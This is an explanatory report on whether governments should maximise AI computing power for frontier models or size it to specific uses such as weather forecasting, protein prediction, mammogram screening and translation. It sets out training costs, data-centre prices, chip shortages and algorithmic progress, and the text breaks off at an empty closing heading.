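# Should states maximise computing power for general AI, or direct what they have to specific uses?

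## What a government is choosing between

Artificial intelligence runs on specialised processors that are expensive and scarce and use a lot of electricity. Since 2023, governments in dozens of countries have put public money into these processors or the models that run on them, and each has had to decide, deliberately or by default, what the computing power is for. A government can build as much as possible in the hope of training the most capable general-purpose systems, and perhaps of reaching artificial general intelligence. Or it can choose specific uses, such as reading medical scans or forecasting the weather, and pay only for the computing power they need.

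*Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter in the Indian government's January 2026 Economic Survey, contrasts "expending scarce resources to chase frontier-scale models" with spending them on "domain-specific AI systems aligned with domestic economic priorities". The word "chase" makes the first option sound worse, and the chapter goes on to argue for the second. Still, any state with limited money, chips and electricity faces this trade-off, because a chip that is training a large language model cannot be used for weather forecasting at the same time.

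### The vocabulary

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. People count it in chips, arithmetic operations or megawatts of data-centre power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the word can also mean the hardware itself. AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), do many calculations in parallel. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total used in training is the usual measure of how much computing went into a model.

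Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models, estimates that one H100, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) counts a model as large-scale if its training took more than 10²³ operations (FLOP), which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. A hundred H100s at full speed would perform 10²³ operations in under twelve days. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to a summary of the Safety Report on the law blog Inside Privacy, and a run of that size would need a hundred thousand H100s to finish in the same time. Real clusters run well below full speed, so both runs would need more chips or more time, but the larger would still take a thousand times as much computation.

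Training is the computation that produces a model by adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine how it responds. The first stage, pre-training, uses the most compute and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on narrower data and needs much less compute. The Safety Report gives the example of a general-purpose model fine-tuned on radiological images. Inference is running a trained model to answer requests or carry out tasks. Newer "reasoning" models work through long intermediate steps before they answer, which makes inference take more compute, so a country that trains no models may still need a lot of hardware.

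Developers release some models with open weights, meaning that anyone with enough chips can download, run and adapt them. They keep others closed and sell access over the internet. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because the term is relative, a cluster that could produce a frontier model one year may not be able to the next. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across nearly all intellectual work. Definitions vary, so two governments that say they want AGI could mean rather different systems. Researchers at Chatham House, the London think tank, for example, use the looser "machine cognition that matches human-level reasoning".

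### Maximising and optimising

Maximising means buying computing power before anyone knows what it will be used for, because the buyer expects AI to become more generally capable with scale and expects uses to follow from that. Optimising means starting with a use, working out how much computing it needs, and then sizing new capacity to fit or reassigning existing capacity.

The two approaches differ in the order of the decisions, and only loosely in the size of the purchase. Optimising means choosing the uses before buying the chips, while maximising means buying first. A weather service that works out that it needs four thousand chips and buys four thousand is optimising. A ministry that buys four hundred because its neighbours have some is spending a tenth as much, but it is not optimising. Nor is it maximising in any useful sense, since four hundred chips will not yield the general capability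 that was supposed to justify buying without a specific use in mind. Each approach also rests on a prediction. A state that maximises is betting that greater scale will keep bringing gains and that it can afford enough of it, while one that optimises is betting that the uses it names today will still matter when the chips arrive.

Actual programmes mix the two. The European Union plans up to five publicly co-funded AI Gigafactories, each with roughly 100,000 advanced processors. The technology-policy think tank interface describes them as designed for the whole life cycle of very large models. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories*, public authorities commit in the tender to buying some computing time as a "strategic anchor customer", while the operators must find buyers for the rest, who may come from outside Europe. Techzine's *EU's €20B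 AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash* reports that when critics asked which companies would use the gigafactories, a European Commission spokesperson answered that the point was "sovereign compute" on which data stays under European law. That is a reason for having some capacity in Europe, but not for any particular amount. Sieker (2025), in *Built for Purpose?*, examines the same clusters through scenarios that begin from demand.

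### Four places to stop

A state could sensibly stop at several points between buying as much computing power as it can and buying only enough for a single task. *Datacenter Delusions*, Anton Leicht's 2025 essay on the computing plans of middle powers (states other than the United States and China that have real resources and influence), distinguishes four thresholds by what a country could do with its own chips.

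The lowest aim is specialised inference, which means having enough capacity to run at home the systems that a country would not want to run abroad. Some of these systems handle confidential or security data. Others, such as software that manages a power grid, would cause damage if a foreign supplier interrupted them, and some must react faster than a distant data centre allows. A government with this aim would first forecast demand from these systems, and would spend heavily on protecting its data centres against espionage and sabotage.

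A more ambitious state would want to run all inference for domestic users at home. The argument resembles the one for energy independence, except that a country can store gas but not a model's answers, so any interruption would have an immediate effect. Leicht is doubtful. The capacity required depends on how efficient inference becomes and which models people use. Domestic inference will often cost more than imported inference, so the state would have to subsidise it or oblige domestic customers to buy it. The country would also still import new chips and models, so it would become only slightly more independent.

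Narrow training requires enough compute for a state to train its own specialised models. The obvious candidates are military systems whose workings should stay secret, and models trained on industrial or personal data that the government does not want to send abroad. Leicht leaves open whether this takes more or less capacity than running all domestic inference.

Frontier training is the highest threshold, and the only one for which Leicht thinks buying every available chip is a reasonable plan. Even then, the country also needs leading researchers and an explanation of why it would succeed. Leicht judged in 2025 that every ambitious late entrant had failed, except perhaps Elon Musk's company xAI.

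The thresholds call for different kinds of equipment, not just more chips. A specialised training run may need a small number of the newest chips, while general inference can use older ones or chips designed only for inference. The buildings also differ, because the owner of a closed frontier model will want strong protection against theft before letting it run abroad, while an open-weight model, which anyone can download, needs no such protection. A government that buys equipment before choosing a threshold may therefore end up with the wrong kind. Leicht thought most middle powers were heading for this "No Man's Land", because their projects typically aimed at 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents within two years, with few provisions for security and no visible estimate of demand.

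Part of that criticism has since weakened. Leicht argued that renting out spare capacity was a poor business because rental prices were volatile and sometimes low, but in November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* still described demand for chips as exceeding supply. In a shortage, a state with idle processors can probably rent them out. It will still have paid for capacity it has no use for itself, unless it bought the capacity to rent out, which Leicht treats separately as becoming an exporter of computing power.

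Governments can also have different degrees of control over the AI they use. "Sovereign AI" is the common label for government-backed computing, models or data meant to increase that control. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that governments wrongly discuss sovereignty as all or nothing. In practice they have what CSET calls "partial sovereignty". India, for example, builds its own language models and datasets but relies on American chips and cloud services. So a government must decide which parts of the system to control, as well as how much computing capacity to have.

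### Whose money, and whose chips

Companies own most AI computing power, which makes it harder to speak of a country choosing how to use it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the study behind much of Epoch AI's cluster data, found that industry's share of total AI compute rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20%. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates the biggest American technology companies' spending on compute at about $670 billion in 2026, or about 2% of US GDP.

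A state can enter this market in several ways. It can buy and own the machines. It can subsidise private ones through tax relief, cheap power or a promise to buy computing time. It can limit itself to permitting private projects, in practice by speeding up planning approval and grid connections. It can also host a foreign company's project, as the United Arab Emirates has agreed to do with the first foreign site of Stargate, the data-centre programme of the American company OpenAI. According to Chatham House, Britain's official plan has three tiers: compute that the public sector owns or allocates, private compute located in Britain, and compute abroad through foreign partners.

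Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, want governments to concentrate on permits. They modelled a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States, with a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion, and found that a one-year delay would cost its owner about $550 million, while losing the usual state tax incentives would cost $338 million. They conclude that governments should clear obstacles and not spend scarce public funds on a lucrative industry. The model relies mainly on public data and, as they concede, on many contestable assumptions. The study also addresses only the narrower question of how to attract private data centres.

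A data centre permit costs the treasury little, but it uses up grid capacity, land and political goodwill, and without conditions it gives the government no say over what the chips do. A state that doubles its national capacity this way leaves the tenant to decide whether to train frontier models, analyse medical scans or do something else. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute is not used by the top AI laboratories. National capacity is therefore a poor guide to whether a country is developing frontier models.

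### Unequal starting points

*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, opens by stating that the United States and China contain 90% of the compute on which frontier AI depends. CNAS updated the index in August 2026, but the figure comes from Epoch AI's data for May 2025 and covers GPU clusters regardless of their use. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) caution that the Chinese part of those data is a lower bound. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has a newer estimate, from October 2026, that traces chips through customs and production records. Epoch AI has also counted chips by owner.

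| What Epoch AI measured | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known GPU clusters, by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| AI compute, by where the chips ended up | since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| AI compute, by owner | end of 2025 | 71% (five largest companies only) | just over 5% |

The United States and China's joint share of computing power by location is 90% on the older measure and about 82% on the newer one. The methods differ, so the lower figure is not evidence that other countries are catching up. The ownership figure for China leaves out smuggled chips, which by Epoch AI's median estimate made up roughly a third of the country's compute through 2025. By location, all other states together have between a tenth and a fifth of the total on either measure, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union below 5%. Chatham House finds that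 only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier, while middle powers engage with it selectively.

Government activity elsewhere is recent. In an early blueprint for national planning, the OECD found that no country had data on its AI compute capacity or a targeted plan for it. The CNAS index, which includes only projects explicitly tied to national strategic interests and backed by material public investment, has one entry for January 2023 and 185 by June 2026. The companion article, *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026), gives 184 in 67 countries. Infrastructure accounts for 59% of the projects, models for 32% and data for 9%, but infrastructure made up 80% of new projects in the first half of 2026. Investment is much more concentrated than the projects are, with ten countries accounting for roughly 90% of the disclosed total, and the Emirates and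 Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. These totals combine announced plans with money already spent.

The large infrastructure share in the index is not evidence of a preference for maximising, because CNAS sorts projects by what they build and not by whether a use came first. The infrastructure entries include 1HealthAI, a Spanish project with a budget of about $97 million for a supercomputer and support services devoted to human, animal and environmental health. That project is an example of optimising, but CNAS puts it in the same category as general-purpose clusters that do not yet have users.

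## What frontier-scale computing costs and how fast the target moves

A state that wants to train a frontier model must first estimate how much computation the training will take. For language models there is a rule of thumb:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments into which developers cut the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations each parameter requires per token. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token, a design called a mixture of experts, and for these the rule counts only the parameters in use.

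Under the rule, training a model with 900 billion parameters on 18.5 trillion tokens of text takes about 10²⁶ FLOP, a level that the largest runs probably passed in 2025. Training a model a third of that size on three times as much text would take the same amount. The smaller model would also be cheaper to run, because inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A state that expects heavy use of its model therefore has a reason to train a smaller one for longer, if it can find enough text.

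Chips and money follow from two further steps, which Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, combine into one formula:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × rental price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's capacity that does useful work. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, assume 15% to 35% utilisation for the main part of training and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour for the H800, which has the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections. At 35% and $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 80 million chip-hours and costs $160 million, and 37,000 chips would finish it in ninety days. At 15%, it would take 87,000 chips to finish in the same time and cost about $375 million.

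*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of how far countries can build their own frontier AI, estimates that 100,000 chips need 130 to 180 megawatts of grid supply. At that rate, 37,000 chips would need about 50 to 65 megawatts.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Mid-range values put the cost at $400 million to $500 million.

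### The rest of the programme

That bill covers renting the machines for one successful run. Buying them costs much more. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that training GPT-4 had an amortised cost of about $40 million, which covers energy and the value the hardware lost during the run. They estimated that buying the hardware would have cost $800 million. A government that buys a cluster for one model pays something like the second figure, and then has to find other uses for the chips.

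Cottier and colleagues also broke down the full development cost of four models from 2020 to 2023, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Computing hardware made up 47–64% of the total, research staff 29–49% and energy only 2–6%. The staff share includes company stock, without which it falls to a third or less of the total. A ministry has no stock to offer, so it would have to pay higher salaries or recruit people who will work for less. It would also need many people. OpenAI listed 284 contributors to GPT-4, up from 25 for GPT-3.

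Failed and exploratory runs are harder to price. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. Later evidence from company accounts suggests a higher multiple. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models it never released. The estimate relies on documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter, and on a guess about how OpenAI spread its research costs over time. Denain and Wu later made the same kind of estimate for two much smaller Chinese developers that had published accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

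| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

So these companies spent between about $3.40 and $9.40 on other research computing for every dollar they spent on final runs. Final runs would probably have a larger share if measured in FLOP rather than dollars, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. These figures are also company-wide totals, whereas Cottier and colleagues counted the cost of developing single models.

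Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive on whether a late entrant can skip most of the experiments by copying what already works. MiniMax's higher share for final training runs suggests that it can, and Anthropic has accused the company of extracting over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models to learn from them. But Z.ai is also behind the frontier, and its share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model whose training cost is very uncertain, and without that model it drops to about 12%. Given this uncertainty, a finance ministry would be unwise to budget for the final run alone.

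Newer figures show the totals growing, though they do not separate final runs from experiments. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI was on course to spend about $9 billion on research computing in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute for all uses in 2026, roughly triple the year before. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

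### The price of a gigawatt

Woodward and Rogoyski describe a cluster of 100,000 chips as the working unit of frontier computing in 2026 and price it at $3 billion to $5 billion. They put a one-gigawatt data centre at nearly $40 billion. Epoch AI's estimates for individual sites, which draw on satellite images, permits and company filings, support the data centre figure. Its *Colossus 2* gives a capital cost of $35.8 billion and 946 megawatts for SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, and its *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* gives $39.3 billion and 1,037 megawatts for the Indiana site that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. Both work out at about $38 billion per gigawatt.

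Woodward and Rogoyski's price for 100,000 chips is less accurate. Colossus 2 opened with about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors, which Epoch AI estimates needed 239 megawatts and cost $9.1 billion. That is $8.3 billion per 100,000 chips, around twice Woodward and Rogoyski's figure, probably because the chips are newer. Each GB200 does the work of about two and a half H100s, so the computing power of 100,000 H100s costs roughly $3.3 billion at Colossus 2's prices. The lower figure is therefore reasonable for H100-class chips but far too low for the ones a government would order now. A plan that promises a number of chips without naming the model doesn't specify the price or the computing power.

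The cost per gigawatt also depends on which power is counted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The total cost was closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of site power, which includes cooling. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), the broker Bernstein estimated about $35 billion in late 2025, while Nvidia gave a figure of $50 billion to $60 billion, which Bernstein suspected was based on future chips.

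Which site is largest depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on 6 November, ranks New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, though another Epoch AI page puts Colossus 2 first by power. Either could be right, because about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4. Colossus 2 is well ahead in computing power, with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s to New Carlisle's 818,000. A single run using all of Colossus 2 at 35% utilisation would complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days, but SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and the software company Cursor.

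### Chips age faster than buildings

The purchase price of a data centre is a poor guide to its annual cost, which depends mostly on how long the chips remain worth running. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site belonging to a large American cloud company costs $8.5 billion a year. That rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. Epoch AI's assumptions about electricity price and use imply a power bill of only about $0.6 billion a year. Woodward and Rogoyski put European industrial electricity at roughly double American prices, which would add another $0.6 billion, about a tenth of the difference between the three-year and seven-year estimates.

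Chips lose value mainly because better ones appear. Cottier and colleagues wrote down their value at the rate at which newer chips improve in performance per dollar, which leaves 72% of the purchase price after one year, 38% after three and 20% after five. They left out hardware failure because its effect seemed small. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America* assumes only three years of operation because data-centre GPUs often last no longer. Shortages help old chips keep their value, since buyers who cannot get new chips will pay for old ones. Epoch AI's records show, for instance, that Anthropic now uses Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI opened in 2024.

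Buildings, substations and grid connections last much longer than servers. In Epoch AI's model, each dollar spent on servers costs 24 cents a year in depreciation and financing, and each dollar spent on the facility costs 13 cents. A site and power supply that a state prepares now can therefore house several generations of chips, whatever the state decides to run on them. However, a hall designed for older machines may need rebuilding, because newer servers draw more power per rack and need liquid cooling, which adds 7–10% to construction costs.

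### Three years later

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of frontier training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Woodward and Rogoyski also give a faster rate, a factor of 3.5 a year since 2020, which they credit to Epoch AI. If a government needs three years to match today's leading run, the leading run by then will cost about 14 times as much at the slower rate (2.4³) and about 43 times as much at the faster one (3.5³). Both rates are in dollars, so they already include the fall in hardware prices.

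Three years is a reasonable time to allow for building a gigawatt site. The large American sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025 took, or were expected to take, between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of total power. SpaceXAI was near the fast end. It began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025 and had the site's first cluster running that October. It put gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get quicker approval.

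The growth rates come from data that end in 2023, but GPT-4.5 fits the slower rate. Cottier and colleagues found that rental prices overstate amortised costs by about a factor of two, which would put GPT-4.5 at $200 million to $250 million. Growth of 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million predicts about $215 million for early 2025. After GPT-4.5, the cost of the final training run becomes a less reliable guide to development spending. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less compute in its final training than GPT-4.5 did, although OpenAI probably spent more on developing it, including experiments.

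The size of the largest data centre is a better indicator of what a new entrant now has to match.

| Measure | Growth per year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of leading runs since 2016 (Cottier and colleagues) | 2.4× | 14× |
| Cost of leading runs since 2020 (Woodward and Rogoyski) | 3.5× | 43× |
| Computing power of the largest site since August 2024 (Epoch AI) | about 3.3× | about 35× |
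| Electrical power of the largest site since mid-2024 (Epoch AI's *AI energy use*) | about 2.3× | about 12× |

The last two rows convert doubling times of seven and ten months. The faster rate is unlikely to continue. The largest site that Epoch AI expects at the start of 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s, a little over three times Colossus 2's capacity in July 2026. Extended over three years, that pace gives a factor of about 11. Companies may announce something larger, but Woodward and Rogoyski also think that growth may be slowing as power, capital and data become the limits. The lower end of the range from 14 to 43 looks like the safer planning figure, but even that would leave a project with a fixed budget far behind. If a state planned a $500 million run and finished it on time in three years, the leaders would by then be spending $7 billion.

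### The falling price of an old frontier

The cost of reaching any fixed level of capability is falling, even as the cost of reaching the frontier rises. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, better methods alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.8 a year. Hardware performance per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Together, these gains cut the cost of a fixed capability by a factor of about 3.7 each year, or about 50 over three years.

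Newer work supports the average rate but makes it harder to apply. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) examined the price of running models, not training them. It found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score had been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, with better algorithms contributing about a factor of three. Over the same period, the price of running the newest frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models grew and reasoned at greater length. A government can therefore expect to pay less over time for a fixed level of service, but more if it insists on the best available model.

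*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured gains in training efficiency to two changes. The switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for 72% of the gains at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better balance between parameters and training tokens, the two quantities in the rule above. Such progress comes in jumps, so a smooth eight-month halving could fail over any particular three years. The gains also depend on scale. For a tiny model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, better algorithms might have brought only a 20-fold improvement, less than better hardware did. National language models are far larger, so this limit applies to them only in part.

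The two trends together give a rough idea of how far behind a smaller spender would be:

lag in years ≈ log(leader's spending ÷ follower's spending) ÷ log(yearly growth in frontier cost × yearly fall in the cost of a fixed capability)

If the leader's spending on training runs grows 2.4-fold a year and the cost of reaching a given capability falls 3.7-fold a year, a state that spends a tenth as much as the leader gets a model about a year behind the frontier. Given the uncertainty in Ho and colleagues' halving time, the range is ten to sixteen months. A state that spends a hundredth as much is about two years behind. If the state then keeps its budget constant while the leader's grows, it falls almost five months further behind each year.

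This calculation understates a follower's costs because it assumes that the follower knows everything the leader knew at the time, and has staff who can apply it without repeating many of the experiments. Multiplying the trends together would suggest a cost of less than $1 million for GPT-4. Woodward and Rogoyski are more cautious, and think that developers could spend single-digit millions of dollars in 2026 to replicate a model that cost tens of millions in 2023. Even at that higher figure, almost any state that can assemble a competent team could afford to replicate an old frontier model. Such a model may be good enough for translating official documents, but Woodward and Rogoyski point out that in cyber defence a country may face adversaries who are using newer ones.

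### Waiting for chips

These prices assume that the chips are available to buy, which has been uncertain in 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski describe material shortages of GPUs and the memory chips that go with them. India's Economic Survey notes that OpenAI signed agreements for 40% of global memory-chip supply with two of the world's three major makers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Even well-funded companies have paid extra to get capacity at short notice. According to the investment-research firm Sacra, Anthropic attributed most of the fall in its margin in the third quarter of 2026 to $5 billion of higher-cost short-term compute.

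The Survey simulates how such shortages would affect a country trying to expand. It uses an agent-based model, in which separate decision-makers, here Indian data-centre operators, follow simple rules and affect one another through their choices. Each operator needs finance, a grid connection and GPUs before it can expand. The simulation covers 40 quarters, or ten years.

In the baseline, demand for data-centre capacity grows 24% a year, operators borrow at 9%, new power capacity takes three years to arrive and India accounts for 4% of world demand for GPUs. Finance is the first constraint, because operators want to expand before their revenue has come in. As they earn more, the queue for finance shortens and a queue for GPUs forms. The GPU queue keeps growing and is the main constraint for most of the ten years. Grid problems occur only occasionally.

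In the second scenario, foreign demand for GPUs grows almost twice as fast as in the baseline. Chip prices rise, projects look less profitable, and banks take much longer to lend. Operators that eventually raise the money still cannot be sure of getting hardware. In the third scenario, foreign demand returns to its baseline, Indian demand grows 32% a year, and investors accept a return of 10% instead of 15%. The wait for finance is two quarters shorter, so operators join the queue for GPUs sooner, and many of them stay there for much of the simulation.

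The Survey rightly presents this as a stress test, not a forecast. The simulation assumes minimum delivery times and treats access to GPUs as a matter of probability, and global supply does not ease in any of the three scenarios. The finding that chips become the lasting bottleneck is therefore partly a result of the set-up. The simulation does show how little cheap credit achieves once hardware is scarce, since subsidised loans then mostly lengthen the queue. The Survey accordingly recommends diversified access to computing power abroad in the medium term and a larger domestic chip industry later on. If new power capacity takes three years and chips lose more than half their value in that time, it also makes sense for a government to start on the grid connection first and order the processors as late as delivery times allow.

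## What specialised AI systems achieve with little computing power

Training an AI system to do one job can take thousands of times less computation than training a frontier model. One of the best-documented public examples is a weather model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation that supplies forecasts to its member states. ECMWF began running its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) operationally in February 2025, alongside its older physics-based model.

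### A ten-day forecast from one chip

AIFS learns from past weather how the atmosphere usually develops, whereas a physics-based model solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. AIFS takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours ahead. For a longer forecast, it repeats this step using its own predictions as input. ECMWF trained it on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather, from 1979 to 2022, and then on ECMWF's own operational records from 2016 to 2022.

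*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington et al., 2025) reports that training the model took about three days on A100 chips, the generation before the H100. Each copy of the model occupied four chips and training used 16 examples at a time, which implies 64 chips if every copy handled one example. An A100 performs at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 64 could perform at most about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP in three days. A frontier training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes at least 20,000 times as much. At $2 per chip-hour, the AIFS run would cost about $9,000, excluding staff and experiments. The trained model produces a ten-day forecast in two and a half minutes on a single A100.

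ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS's errors are 5 to 15% lower than the physics-based model's for most variables, at ranges of up to 15 days. For rainfall, this gives up to a day of extra warning. AIFS also predicts where tropical cyclones will go much better, but tends to underestimate their strength. Its grid is coarser, with points about 31 kilometres apart compared with 9 for the physics-based model, which ECMWF still considers indispensable for fine detail.

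In July 2025 ECMWF added a version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts, to show the range of possible weather. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models on some measures, including surface temperature. A second generation, released in May 2026, included forecasts of waves and snow cover. In *Implementation of AIFS v2*, Clare, Hahner and colleagues found that this generation cut errors in wave height by around 10% compared with the newest physics-based model.

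### Proteins and mammograms

Some years earlier, a specialised system in biology also succeeded with little computing power. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a DeepMind model that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind trained the model mainly on the public archive of measured structures, using 64 of Google's TPU v3 chips for about eleven days. That is at most 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, close to the figure for AIFS.

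The test was a blind contest in which the organisers withheld newly measured protein structures until entrants had submitted their predictions. AlphaFold's median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best entrant's was 2.8 ångström.

Medical systems need a more demanding test, because a model that scores well on stored images may not help patients. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 80,000 women attending breast screening to one of two procedures. In the usual one, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk, and two radiologists read only the highest-scoring ones while one radiologist read the rest. In the trial's first report (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), the procedure using software found 244 cancers, compared with 203 for the usual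 one. It required 44% fewer readings and had a similar rate of false alarms.

Detecting more cancers does not necessarily mean better care, since some would never have caused harm. The trial's final results in 2026 were more informative because they included cancers that appeared between screening rounds. Among about 106,000 women, there were 1.55 such cancers per thousand in the software group and 1.76 in the other group. The trial was designed to show only that the software was no worse on this measure, and it did.

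### A canton's translation tool

Ticino is one of two Swiss cantons with Italian as an official language, so its administration has to translate a lot of documents, many of them confidential. Employees may use online services such as DeepL, but must first remove sensitive details by hand. The canton wanted a translation tool that would run in its own data centre.

According to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*, a local company, Artificialy, built the tool from Apertus, an open-weight language model that two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Artificialy fine-tuned the smaller one in stages, on increasingly selective language data and finally on human translations and feedback from people. It then compared several models on its own benchmark:

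| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Apertus 8B before fine-tuning | 90% |
| Llama Scout, from Meta | 91.4% |
| Apertus 70B | 92% |
| Apertus 8B after fine-tuning | 94% |

Fine-tuning therefore improved the small model's results more than a nearly ninefold increase in parameters did. However, the differences are only a few points, and the company that sells the tool ran the test and did not compare the tool with a current frontier model. The canton planned a trial with about 100 employees who translate every day. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype* later reported that the migration office benefits most, because it handles personal documents in many languages. A count of the errors that its staff still have to correct would be better evidence than the benchmark.

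CNAS uses the case to illustrate a trade-off in which countries accept "diminished capability for domestic control". According to Artificialy's figures, the canton's system performed at least as well as Llama Scout. The best closed models may have been more capable, but staff would have had to anonymise documents before sending them to one.

Fine-tuning took little computing power because others had already trained Apertus. *Apertus* (2025), the release statement from ETH, EPFL and CSCS, reports that its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule for estimating training compute, that took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP for the smaller model. If Artificialy fine-tuned that model on a billion tokens, a high estimate for one task, it would have needed about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP more, or a day and a half on one H100.

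| Training run | FLOP | Runs that 10²⁶ FLOP would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Apertus 8B on a billion tokens (illustration) | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 2 million |
| AIFS | at most 5 × 10²¹ | at least 20,000 |
| AlphaFold | at most 7.5 × 10²¹ | at least 13,000 |
| Apertus 8B from scratch | 7 × 10²³ | about 140 |

All these figures cover final runs only. Experiments would add to every row, as they do at the frontier.

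### Why narrow systems can be cheap

A general model must handle any request, and much of its training goes into knowledge that a particular user will never need. AIFS predicts a fixed list of quantities, such as temperature, wind and rainfall, at set points on a grid. Its designers can also build in facts about those quantities. An earlier version sometimes predicted negative rainfall, so Moldovan and colleagues added a final step that turns negative values into zero. They also made the model calculate rain from rising warm air as a fraction of total rain, so that it can never exceed the total. Rain forecasts improved substantially, partly because the model no longer had to learn to predict exactly zero on dry days.

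Good data also reduce the computation needed. The ERA5 dataset provides a complete, consistent record of the atmosphere over more than four decades. The right answer for each training example is the weather six hours later, so people don't have to grade the model's output, as they often do with a chatbot.

A clear measure can still be slightly the wrong one to optimise. AIFS's single-forecast version minimises average squared error, which penalises a misplaced storm twice, once where it was forecast and once where it struck. The model can lower its expected error by blurring the storm, which makes extremes too weak. Clare and colleagues found that some changes in the second version made the simulated atmosphere more realistic without directly improving its scores, so ECMWF needed meteorologists to notice the improvement.

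### What they depend on

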